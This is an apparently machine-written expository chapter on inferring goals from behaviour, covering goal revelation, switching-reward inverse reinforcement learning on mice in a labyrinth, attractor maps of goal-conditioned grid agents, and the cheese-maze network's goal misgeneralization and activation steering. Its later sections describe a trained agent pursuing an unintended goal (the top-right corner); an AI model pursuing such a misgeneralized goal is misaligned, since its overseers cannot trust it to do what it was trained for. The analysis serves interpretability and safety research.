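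Some subgoals don't appear on such a map. Suppose the door is locked and the key is on a hook at the far side of the hall. On either errand to the rooms beyond, the messenger fetches the key first. The key is a subgoal in the ordinary sense, because she wants it only to get through the door. But with those two errands as the possible goals, the goal information is 0 bits all the way to the hook and back to the door. The door also scores 0, although a method that looks for bottlenecks would mark it. The calculation finds only the places where different goals require different actions, so it misses a means that serves every goal equally well.

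Archer's and van Dijk's calculations both use a floor plan and a set of goals to determine how an ideal agent would move, without any record of a real agent. They therefore give the same map of subgoals for a messenger who plans from door to door as for one who works out the whole route before she sets off. Pauses at the fork would be some evidence that a messenger makes her choice there.

The waypoints that Archer and colleagues found also depend on the rules of the building. Their agent wastes only a step when it runs into a wall, so it can use the walls as guides. They point out that a larger penalty for hitting a wall would make the agent avoid walls and corners, and it would then need different waypoints even if its goals stayed the same.

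Van Dijk and colleagues exclude agents that pursue several goals at once, because the agent in their model keeps one goal until it achieves or abandons it. Their calculation therefore cannot cover the household that trades warmth against money unless somebody defines each possible trade-off as a separate goal.

### A hundred goals and two behaviours

Watching the messenger's whole route would tell an observer more than watching one step, but still only a limited amount. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study how much power people keep when an AI system acts alongside them. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between a person's goal and the whole path that follows. If the world is deterministic and the observer can see every move, goal revelation is the sum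 of the new information about the goal at each step. For the messenger it is 1 bit, all of it from the fork.

A goal can stay hidden because another goal leads to the same behaviour, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call aliasing. It can also stay hidden because different behaviours lead to paths that the observer can't tell apart, which they call ambiguity. Let Z be the group of goals that produce the same behaviour as G, and let ξ be the observed path. The uncertainty left after watching is then

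H(G | ξ) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | ξ),

where the first term on the right is aliasing and the second is ambiguity. They disclose that the language model Claude drafted the paper's text and derivations, but this equation is easy to check. A goal affects the path only through the behaviour it produces, so once we know the behaviour, the path adds nothing about which goal in the group is the right one.

Goal revelation therefore can't exceed the entropy of Z. If a hundred equally likely goals produce only two observable behaviours, an observer learns at most one bit on average, however skilfully the agent acts. The goals have an entropy of 6.64 bits, so at least 5.64 bits remain. She learns the most when fifty goals produce each behaviour, which leaves her with fifty candidates. If ninety-nine goals produce one behaviour and a single goal produces the other, she learns only 0.08 bits on average.

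Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also measured both causes in 50,000 random choice problems with five goals, eight actions and a single step. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty about the goal, the outcome removed 0.50 on average. Ambiguity accounted for 1.69 of the remaining bits and aliasing for 0.14. These proportions are weak evidence about longer tasks, because chance plays a large part in a single step with random outcomes. But aliasing occurred in a third of the problems even though each goal was a different outcome.

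Goal revelation also doesn't show whether the agent gets what it wants. In another of their examples, a device gives a user whichever of two outcomes she is pursuing 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in the same way whichever one she is pursuing. Its goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Swapping its wires so that each choice leads to the other outcome leaves goal revelation at 0.9 bits, but the user then never gets what she wants. MEG has the same weakness, as the mouse that drinks when hungry and eats when thirsty showed.

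Watching for longer can remove some aliasing. If the office and the workshop each had fifty desks, an observer who stopped at the fork would learn one bit, while one who followed the messenger to a desk could learn all 6.64 bits. Watching for longer doesn't help when several motives lead to the same desk. If the messenger goes to that desk every day, she may be delivering letters or visiting a friend who works there, and more days of observation won't show which. The observer could find out by moving the friend to the other room and seeing where the messenger goes.

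## Mice in a maze: fitting several reward functions to one animal

A mouse can't report its goals, so an observer has to infer them from where it goes. Inverse reinforcement learning is a systematic way to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores each state or action, and learns to behave in ways that collect a lot of reward. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) points out that infinitely many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour, so every method needs some further assumption to choose among them.

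Classic methods for fitting a reward function to behavior look for one that holds throughout, so they assume a single goal. Since 2022, several groups have let the reward function change over time and tested their methods on the same recordings of mice in a labyrinth.

### Ten thirsty mice

Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published the recordings in 2021. Every route from the entrance of their maze splits in two six times before reaching a dead end, which gives 127 places (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64), 64 of them dead ends. A port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Ten mice that had been kept short of water moved freely through the maze in the dark for seven hours. Within the first hour they began taking the direct route from the entrance to the port, which requires six correct turns in a row.

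A mouse passes each junction on that route both on its way to drink and on its way out, so a single reward that depends only on position predicts its moves there poorly. The mouse that switched between cheese and water posed the same difficulty, but here nobody has a minute-by-minute record of the animal's thirst.

### Goals that fade in and out

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, treat the mouse's reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few fixed "goal maps":

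r_t(s) = α₁(t) u₁(s) + α₂(t) u₂(s) + …

Here u₁(s) is the reward that the first map gives to place s, and α₁(t) is the weight of that map at time t. The weights change only a little from one step to the next, because thirst and tiredness build up over many turns. The fitting procedure improves the maps with the weights fixed, then the weights with the maps fixed, and repeats until neither changes.

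For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues found one map that rewards the water port and another that rewards home. An "explore" map appeared only for a second cohort of ten mice, which had not been deprived of water and had no port in their maze. Because the cohorts differed in both thirst and the presence of a port, the comparison doesn't show which of these accounts for the difference in maps.

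Because the model adds the maps together, it can describe a mouse that wants water and home at the same time, as the household wanted both warmth and money. But adding also makes the division into goals arbitrary. Let w and h be the weights on the water map and the home map. We can replace the two maps with "water plus home" and "water minus home", weighted by (w + h)/2 and (w − h)/2, and the total reward and every predicted move stay the same. The model favours small maps and slowly changing weights, but this doesn't settle the choice, because it favours both pairs equally once they are on the same scale. We find "water" and "home" easier to understand, but the mouse's movements are not evidence for that pair over the other.

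Zhu and colleagues assume instead that the animal switches abruptly between reward functions. Each move follows one function from a small set, and the chance of switching depends only on the current function. Each function then has to explain some of the moves by itself, so the functions can't be mixed in the same way.

Zhu's method predicted behaviour better than Ashwood's, both for the real mice and for a simulated traveller on a 5-by-5 grid. The simulation favoured Zhu's method because the traveller did switch goals abruptly, with a 30% chance each time it hit a barrier. In that simulation, Zhu's method also did better when both methods had only a single fixed reward, so some of its lead comes from how it fits a reward rather than from switching.

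### A model with hidden modes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also assumes abrupt switches, but lets them depend on where the mouse is. At every step the mouse is in one of a few hidden modes, z, which are not labelled in advance.

Each mode has its own reward map. The reward depends on the mouse's current place and, in the main version of the model, on the place it has just left. The previous place matters at the port, because a mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by staying.

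The map determines how the mouse moves in that mode. Q_z(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in place s, where each further step of delay reduces a reward by 5%. The mouse takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q_z(s, a)/α), the same form as the predictions in MEG. When α is small, the mouse almost always takes the best action.

The switching rule is a table of probabilities P(z′ | z, s), the chance of entering mode z′ from mode z at place s. A mouse that has just reached the port can therefore be more likely to switch modes than one in a distant corridor.

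Neither the modes nor the maps are known in advance, so the fitting procedure alternates between estimating one and the other. It starts with a guess at the maps and the switching rule, then calculates how probable each mode is at every step. For example, suppose a mouse moves toward the port 90% of the time in one mode and 10% of the time in another, and a mode lasts into the next step 95% of the time. Starting from even odds, one move toward the port raises the probability of the first mode to 90%. Allowing for a possible switch lowers it to 86% before the next move, and a second move toward the port raises it to 98%. The procedure also works backwards from the end of the recording, so a drink counts as evidence about the mode in which the run began.

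It then adjusts the maps and the switching rule to make the recorded moves more probable, weighting each move by the probability of each mode. The numbers stabilize after 50 to 100 rounds.

### Water, home and explore

Ke and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, whereas earlier studies had used short, similar runs of about 20 steps. They fitted the model to 80% of the stretches and kept the rest for testing. With three modes, one reward map had high values at the port, one at the entrance and one across the rest of the maze, so they called the modes water, home and explore. They had not given the model the location of the port or the entrance.

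In the test data, the mouse drank near the end of the water stretches. When Ke and colleagues removed either the effect of location on switching or the effect of the previous location on reward, the model often switched back and forth rapidly and produced "water" stretches in which the mouse never visited the port.

The mode names fit only loosely. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mouse in explore mode earns 0.7 for reaching the port from elsewhere, so this mode includes some interest in water. The home mode is ambiguous too, because the entrance is the root of the tree and every route from one half of the maze to the other passes through it. A mouse crossing from a dead end on one side to a dead end on the other first makes six moves that look just like going home.

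*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the table of switching probabilities with a small neural network with a memory, so switching can depend on the mouse's whole path so far. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker compared the methods by the average log probability of each move in held-out data, where higher is better. A single reward scored −0.87. With three modes, Ke's model scored −0.73 and their own scored −0.65. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 42%, 48% and 52% for the mouse's actual move.

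### How many modes?

A model with four modes can always fit the recorded moves at least as well as one with three, because it can include the same three and never use the fourth. Researchers therefore choose the number of modes by testing each model on data left out of the fit, or by subtracting a penalty for complexity from its fit score.

Ke and colleagues tried two to five modes. They call three the best fit in their main text, but report in their appendix that the held-out score levelled off only beyond four. Adding a fourth mode mostly split "explore" into two with similar maps, so they kept three for simplicity. Sheng and colleagues report the full scores for their model.

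| Number of modes | Average log probability on held-out data | Typical probability of the mouse's move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.760 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.646 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.587 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.546 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.521 | 59% |

They describe this as a plateau beginning at four and also settle on three. They chose three because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, exploring makes a natural third mode, and Ke and colleagues had used three. But the score is still rising at six. Going from three modes to six adds 0.125, more than the 0.110 gained by going from one to two.

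The Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for extra parameters, wouldn't select three modes either. It subtracts ½ ln n from the log probability for each parameter, where n is the number of observations. The 238 stretches contain 119,000 steps, so the penalty is about 5.8 per parameter. Each mode has a reward for each of four actions in 127 places, or 508 parameters, so an extra mode adds roughly 3,000 to the penalty. On the training data, the fourth mode improves the total log probability by about 6,700, the fifth by 5,300 and the sixth by 3,000. Taken at face value, these numbers support five modes, and the sixth mode's improvement roughly equals its penalty.

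Sheng's scores may be too high, because the network that picks the mode for each step takes as input the move the mouse makes at that step. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, so that nobody can predict its turns. A network given each turn can assign a left-turning mode to the left turns and a right-turning mode to the right turns, and the model will then seem to predict them all. More modes make this easier. If the network was also given the moves during testing, some of the rise in the table, and some of the lead over Ke's model, may be an artefact. Ke's test score doesn't have this problem, because Ke's model predicts each move only from what came before.

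In practice, researchers often stop adding modes when they can no longer name them. Sheng and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The held-out score rose from −1.81 with two modes to −0.82 with six, without levelling off. They present only four modes because with five or more, the stretches in each mode became too short to interpret. They call the four approach or depart (moving toward or away from an object), grasp, carry and idle (doing very little).

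Zhu and colleagues defend setting the number of modes by hand because it lets researchers choose how finely to distinguish between intentions. They add that many methods that find the number automatically create redundant modes and switch rapidly between them. Researchers' choices also affect how long each stretch in a mode lasts. For the mice, Sheng and colleagues penalized changing mode from one step to the next, which partly explains the long, tidy stretches in their results.

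### Is a mode a goal?

A mode is a set of moves that one reward map explains well, and things other than goals can produce such a set. A mouse that has run to the port a hundred times may keep doing so out of habit. Its beliefs may also change while its goal stays the same. Early in the night a thirsty mouse doesn't know where the water is, so "explore" followed by "water" may be one continuous search for a drink. Tiredness could send a mouse home even if nothing else draws it there.

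*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) shows how similar a description in terms of habits can be to one in terms of goals. Its method first describes behaviour as a changing mixture of recurring motifs. A formula then converts the motifs' weights into the weights of a reward function by subtracting a term for the value of what comes later. The formula gives a reward function whether the animal is pursuing a goal or only repeating a routine.

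An experimenter could separate habit from thirst by letting a trained mouse drink its fill before returning it to the maze. If the mouse still ran straight to the port, "water-seeking" would be a poor name for the mode.

Brain recordings provide another check on the fitted rewards. Ke and colleagues also fitted their model to mice wandering in an empty arena with no explicit rewards, where each "move" was a change from one kind of behaviour to another, such as from sniffing to grooming. They found five modes and compared the reward map for each with the level of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The correlation was 0.48 in one mode and 0.04 in another. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 for mice from the same arena experiment, so the inferred reward accounts for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. These results are some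 evidence that the fitted rewards reflect something in the animal, though the evidence is weak for most of the modes.

Pooling data from several animals can also produce a model with goals that no single animal switches between. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) contrasts one mouse in the labyrinth that kept returning to the water port with another that ranged much more widely. If the first wanted only water and the second only to explore, fitting one model to both would yield two modes even though each mouse had only one goal. To rule this out, one has to check that switches occur within a single animal's recording, as they do in the stretches that Ke and colleagues display.

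Mice can also share goals and differ only in how often they switch between them. The same paper simulates an agent that explores and, at each step, has a probability p of setting off for the port. After a drink, it has to explore for seven steps before it can set off again. It then explores for another two steps on average if p = 0.5, and another fifty if p = 0.02. An agent with p = 0.02 would look much more inclined to explore, although both agents follow the same two policies.

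### One reward with a memory

The several modes might also come from a single goal in an animal that remembers what it has done. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer a single history-dependent reward function from behaviour. They use a reward machine, which is a small set of memory states, each of which can have its own rewards, and a rule for moving between them. For the mouse, the machine might reward drinking until the mouse drinks, then reward reaching the entrance until it gets there, and then start again.

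This is the enlarged-state repair, whereas the hidden modes give each context its own goal. One can often translate between the two, but they don't always predict the same behaviour. In Ke's model, a mouse in water mode values its moves as if that mode would last forever. A mouse with one reward and a memory takes into account what it will want after the drink. Suppose the maze had two water ports, equally far from the mouse, but one nearer the exit. The mouse with one reward would prefer the port nearer the exit, while the mouse in water mode would have no preference. The labyrinth can't be used for this test because it has only one port and only one direct route between any two places.

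The published comparisons are unfair to the single-goal model. In both Ke's and Sheng's work, the single reward depends only on the current place and action, while the rival models can also use the past. Some of the advantage of several modes may therefore come from memory. Ke and colleagues found that letting the reward depend on the last three or four places improved the held-out score further, while the division into modes hardly changed. Settling the question would require giving a single reward the same amount of history and comparing again. The computation grows quickly with their method, since even two places out of 127 make 16,129 combinations.

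### How finely to divide a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behaviour can't settle such questions. They describe a goal as a list of statements that have to be true for the agent to have reached it, and ask how one could tell a goal with n statements from the same goal with one added. If a tennis player always wins quickly, for example, her record fits both the goal of winning and the goal of winning within a certain time.

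In the labyrinth, the first statement might be "the mouse is at the port" and the second "at least 90 seconds have passed since its last drink". A mouse that never comes back early satisfies both statements every time it returns. One can keep adding statements, or split "explore" into exploring the left half of the maze and exploring the right half. This is partly why Rajcic and Søgaard hold, as they did for the mouse and its cheese, that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a model fits the animal.

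They also doubt that an animal needs to represent a particular goal. They cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice track their progress through a task. On that view, the modes could be stages in a familiar routine, and asking which places the mouse "wants" might be the wrong question.

The best reply is that models which fit the same recording can still differ in how well they predict the next one. Ke and colleagues' model with three modes predicted the mice's moves better than a model with a single reward and no memory, and this comparison doesn't require a definition of "wanting water". Prediction can also favour the simpler model. In the empty arena, letting the reward depend on the previous behaviour made the held-out score worse, so Ke and colleagues left that dependence out there. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided researchers state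 the assumptions behind them.

We still can't use predictive accuracy to choose between the two ways of dividing the goal maps, and the labyrinth scores don't show that three modes are better than four or five. Even a model that clearly predicts best can be wrong about the goals. Sheng and colleagues simulated a traveller that tries to reach one corner of a grid and grows more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier. Their model predicted the traveller's moves best, but its estimate of the original goal had an average error of 2.40, compared with 2.06 for a method that assumed a single reward throughout. Their model did better on the goal of giving up, with an error of 5.60 against 6.74. The researchers could measure these errors only because they had programmed both goals into the traveller.

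## Two trained maze agents: a goal given as input and a goal set by context

An observer doesn't have to infer an agent's goal if the experimenter supplies it as part of the input. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained small neural networks that receive the coordinates of the agent's current cell on a grid and of the cell it should reach. Each network estimates how valuable each neighbouring cell is for reaching that goal, and the agent moves to the one with the highest estimate. The goal coordinates serve as the context, so the agent's target changes when they do.

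### A map for each command

In the main experiments the grid had 8 by 8 cells, and the agent could move up, down, left or right. If it tried to move off the grid, it stayed where it was. It earned a reward only when it reached the goal, and each network trained on 500 runs. Dash then switched off the random exploration used in training, so under a given command the agent always made the same move from the same cell.

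Each command g therefore defines an arrow from every cell s to the next cell, f_g(s). The grid is finite, so a path along the arrows must eventually return to a cell it has already visited. Every path ends at the goal, at some other cell where the agent stays, or in a loop. Each of these is an attractor, and their basins divide up the whole grid.

The agent's rule for choosing moves limits how a run can end wrongly. The agent has no action for waiting, so it can stay in a cell only by pushing against an edge or a wall. Barring exact ties, it can loop only between two neighbouring cells, which happens where the network's estimates have a false peak. If the agent goes from A to B and then to a different cell C, C must have a higher estimate than A, because the agent could have gone back to A. In a loop of more than two cells, the estimates two steps apart would therefore have to keep rising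 all the way round, which is impossible.

Maps from a single network can differ sharply depending on the commanded cell. When Dash commanded one network to reach cell (3, 4), the agent got there from every starting cell. For cell (4, 3), diagonally next to it, the agent got stuck in a loop in the upper part of the grid from most starting cells. For cell (7, 3), on the edge, the agent never arrived, and its paths ended in several places.

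If the commands were spread evenly over all 64 cells and an observer who couldn't see them picked one cell as the target, even a perfect agent would end up there in only about one run in 64. Scored against their actual commands, the 20 networks that Dash trained this way succeeded in 44% of runs on average, ranging from 26% to 67%.

| Grid and training | Average success | Commands where the goal's basin covers at least 75% of the grid | Commands where one wrong basin covers at least 50% |
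|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8, estimates corrected after each step | 44% | 34% | 51% |
| The same, with more practice on goals at the edge | 46% | 35% | 55% |
| 8 by 8, estimates corrected from the outcome of whole runs | 18% | 6% | 46% |
| 8 by 8, with walls and a narrow passage | 31% | 11% | 37% |
| 12 by 12 | 18% | 10% | 65% |

In the remaining maps, several basins shared the grid. Across all five conditions, when a wrong basin dominated, it covered 73% of the grid on average, and the goal's basin covered only 8%. When the goal's basin dominated, it covered 94%.

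The goal is an attractor in these maps partly by convention. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal, so Dash draws an arrow from the goal to itself. If the run continued, an agent at a goal in the middle of the grid would have to leave it, because the agent can't choose to wait. Leaving would violate Butterfield's staying condition even if the agent came straight back.

### Predicting failure from the cells next to the goal

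The agent can enter the goal only from a neighbouring cell. Dash defines local goal support as the share of the goal's neighbours from which the agent steps onto the goal. If this share is zero, no run that starts elsewhere can reach the goal. If it is one half or less, Dash predicts that the agent will reach the goal from fewer than a quarter of the starting cells, which counts as failure.

In the main setting, 92% of the goals that this rule picked out failed, and they made up 93% of all failures. Every goal with zero support failed, but those goals made up only 17% of the failures.

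The rule also scored well in the other conditions, but in two of them the agent failed so often that always predicting failure would have scored well too. On the larger grid, that prediction would have been right about 78% of the time, compared with 88% for the rule. The gain was much bigger in the main setting, where the figures were 52% and 92%.

The rule needs at most four arrows per goal instead of the whole map, but it can't guarantee success. For 34 goals in the main setting, the agent stepped onto the goal from all four neighbours but still reached it from only 59% of starting cells on average. More distant cells led into other basins.

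The training procedure may explain some of the missing support. Each update corrects the network's estimate for the cell the agent is leaving, and a run ends when the agent reaches the goal. The network is therefore never corrected on the goal cell under that command, and has to extrapolate its estimate from other cells and commands. If that estimate is too low, the agent walks past its goal.

### Attractor entropy

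Entropy can describe where an agent will end up from a random cell, just as it described the messenger's next move. If pᵢ is the share of cells in basin i, our uncertainty is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Vilela Mendes, in *Structure-generating mechanisms in agent-based models*, calls this quantity attractor entropy. Krawitz and Shmulevich, in *Basin Entropy in Boolean Network Ensembles*, call it basin entropy and use it for networks of on-off switches, which are simple models of gene regulation. *Permutation order governs basin entropy in critical one-input Boolean networks* (2026) points out that "basin entropy" also refers to a different measure, which depends on how finely one divides the state space.

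If three basins cover 60%, 30% and 10% of the grid, the attractor entropy is 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 = 1.295 bits. It would be 0 with a single basin and 1.58 bits with three equal ones. Dash uses a related index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², the probability that two random starting cells lead to different endings. For these shares it is 0.54.

Attractor entropy doesn't distinguish an agent with several goals from an agent that often fails at one. For example, a cat with three favourite places to sleep might settle in its basket from 60% of starting points in the house, on the windowsill from 30% and on the sofa from 10%. A delivery robot with orders to go to the kitchen might get there from 60% of starting points, jam in a corner from 30% and circle a table from 10%. Both have an attractor entropy of 1.30 bits. So does a worse robot that reaches the kitchen from 10% of starting points, jams in the corner from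 60% and circles the table from 30%, because the formula doesn't include which basin belongs to the goal.

A low entropy doesn't show that an agent reaches its goal, either. On the 8 by 8 grid, an agent that ends up in the same wrong place from all 63 cells other than the goal has an entropy of 0.12 bits, close to the 0 bits of an agent that always succeeds. Systems with no goals can also have a higher entropy. Krawitz and Shmulevich give an average of 0.61 nats, or 0.89 bits, for very large systems in which each state's successor is chosen at random.

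We can call the robot's corner and the wrong endings on Dash's grids failures only because we know the commands. Without a record of them, a corner where the agent ended up from half the grid would look like one of its goals. An observer could get some evidence by varying the command. If the agent ends up in the same corner under many different commands, the corner itself attracts it, but if this happens under only one command, the cause is more likely a local flaw in the network's estimates.

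### Cheese or corner

Another maze agent was given no command. Lauro Langosco and colleagues built its task for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a game in which a mouse looks for cheese. The idea for the task goes back to a 2019 proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). If the rewarded object always lies in the same part of a maze during training, an agent may learn to seek that place instead of the object. Goal misgeneralization is Langosco and colleagues' term for an agent that remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

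In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the fifth of 15 networks trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese for the nth network was always somewhere in the top-right n by n squares. The fifth network has 3.5 million parameters and trained on 100,000 mazes. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes, headed for the top-right corner in others, and reached neither in a few.

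The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually coincide at first and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. Before that square, the mouse's moves don't show whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner, just as the messenger's moves in the hall didn't show her errand.

In 5,239 mazes with such a split, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Under a one-goal measure, it would look like a fairly competent but unreliable cheese-seeker if the target were the cheese, and like an agent that usually fails if the target were the corner.

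To find out whether the choice was predictable, Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The longer any of these distances was, the less likely the mouse was to go to the cheese. The model predicted 82.4% of the choices correctly. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors. Most of that improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

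Mini and colleagues were surprised that the straight-line distance to the cheese affected whether the mouse pursued it, even after they controlled for the number of steps. Only the number of steps should matter to a mouse that plans its route, so they suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. The evidence for this is weaker in the other networks. When they fitted the same model to 13 of the networks, straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

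They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. Predictability alone doesn't establish this, because an agent with one goal can also fail predictably. A short-sighted mouse that wants only cheese would head for the corner where cheese has always been whenever it couldn't see any. It would also miss the cheese more often when the cheese was far away.

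### Eleven channels

There is also evidence from inside the network. To turn an image of the maze into a move, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. About halfway through, 32,768 of them form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected pictures of these channels and found eleven with high values where the cheese was.

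They tested these channels by replacing the activations in them with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should redirect the mouse when the cheese in the other maze is somewhere else, and do nothing when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but also other information.

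A second test gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities by 1.26%, and swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the second figure should be close to zero, but it was higher than the 0.60% for eleven channels picked at random. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, but point out that an average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

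### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then tried to steer the mouse by setting a single activation in one of the eleven channels to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. This is close to what Flint meant by retargetability, since changing one number in 32,768 gave the system a different target.

The control was only partial. To measure it, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route. This averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every step had these probabilities, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% of the time with all eleven. After a wrong move, the mouse can still turn round and reach the target.

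The edits worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner and less well in large mazes. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, which suggests the network also tracks cheese in ways Mini and colleagues hadn't found.

They had more success with whole patterns of activations. Their "cheese vector" is the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese. For a "top-right vector", they compared the activations for a maze with those for a version whose path reached further up into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for that corner.

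Neither vector had the opposite effect when reversed. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't keep it away from the corner. So the vectors don't behave as if they set the strength of two desires. In most of the mazes that Mini and colleagues examined, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the subtraction seems to stop the mouse from seeing the cheese rather than from wanting it.

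The short-sighted mouse therefore remains a possible explanation. The edits show that the mouse approaches whatever the channels mark as cheese, so it neither avoids cheese nor is indifferent to it. But a mouse that values reaching the corner in itself and one that goes there hoping to find cheese would respond to the edits the same way.

The network receives only the current image and has no memory, so what it does in the corner can't depend on whether it has already looked there. This means we can't use the test we could use with an animal, where we would wait until it found the corner empty and see whether it looked elsewhere, as the partygoer did when she found no ginger ale in the pantry.

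### Two basins in one maze

Because the mouse has no memory, we can draw one of Dash's maps for each maze, using the most likely move from every square. Mini and colleagues drew similar maps, with arrows that show the balance of probabilities for each square. In one of their examples, the mouse goes to the cheese from nearby squares and toward the top right from everywhere else, although it stops short of the corner.

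This maze resembles the track with two hollows. The mouse goes to the cheese from some squares and to an area near the corner from others, even though the maze stays the same. But the mouse always starts at the bottom left, so ordinary runs show only one of the two endings.

Part of the apparent change of goal between mazes may therefore be a shift in the boundary between two basins. When the cheese is close to the decision square, its basin is more likely to include the mouse's route from the start. Starting the mouse from every square would show how large each basin is, and whether distant cheese in a given maze attracts the mouse from a few squares or from none.

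### Later evidence

Later studies used other networks, so they bear on these findings only indirectly. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a network of a different design on the standard version of the maze game. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to detect from its activations whether one particular square contained cheese. The probes were almost perfect in most layers.

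That confirms such networks keep track of the cheese, but it is little evidence about goals. The probe on the first layer already scored 99.88% on a measure that penalizes both missed cheese and false alarms. Cheese is visible in the image, so a probe can find it before the network has done much processing. Oozeer and colleagues also traced one probe back to filters that respond to cheese, and describe these results as preliminary. When they disabled the last convolutional layer, the agent still solved mazes but took more steps. That fits Mini's finding that no single part of the network is responsible for reaching the cheese.

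*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how easily one can mistake a quirk of perception for a goal. It re-examines another of Langosco's experiments, in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line and later seemed to care more about its colour than its shape. It reproduces the behaviour and traces it to which of the image's red, green and blue channels the network happened to use to detect the line, a choice that training had left open.

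The broadest evidence comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. Afterwards, they tested all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, putting two objects in each maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

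They found that a single score for each object explained most of the choices. In their model, the probability that an agent prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)),

so an advantage of one point means that the agent chooses A 73% of the time. When they fitted the scores on three quarters of the data, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. One ranking thus does most of the work that would otherwise need a separate goal for each pair. The cheese and the corner might also have fixed scores, with distance reducing the pull of the cheese. But Brown and Young ran 100 mazes for each pair, so differences in distance largely averaged out, and their result doesn't test this.

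They also found that agents later trained on a second object still tended to favour the colour or shape of the first, even when the second object had neither. Someone who knew only an agent's most recent task would have missed part of what it was likely to pursue.

### With and without a command

Mini and colleagues had no command to read, but they knew that training had rewarded cheese and that the cheese had always been near one corner, so they knew which two targets to consider. They found the eleven channels by searching the network for the position of the cheese. If the network had also pursued a third target that nobody suspected, this search could easily have missed it.

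Mini and colleagues add to the behavioural statistics some evidence that the two pulls are partly separate. They could weaken the pull of the cheese with one vector and strengthen that of the corner with another, and in the example they show, applying both vectors at once produced both effects. An observer who only moved the cheese would have trouble separating the two pulls, because moving it changes its distance from both the corner and the mouse. Deleting one task from the patrol robot's controller gave similar evidence of two goals, but the engineers had written that controller and could remove the task completely.

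The largest gap is that Mini and colleagues located signals for the cheese but not the part of the network that weighs the cheese against the corner. Their three distances help predict whether the mouse will go to the cheese, but the predictions are wrong for about one maze in six. Dash's maps show where a false peak has captured the agent, but not why training produced that peak. However, Dash's experimenter can change the target by entering new coordinates, while Mini and colleagues' network has no such input.

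## Language-model agents with several goals in one task

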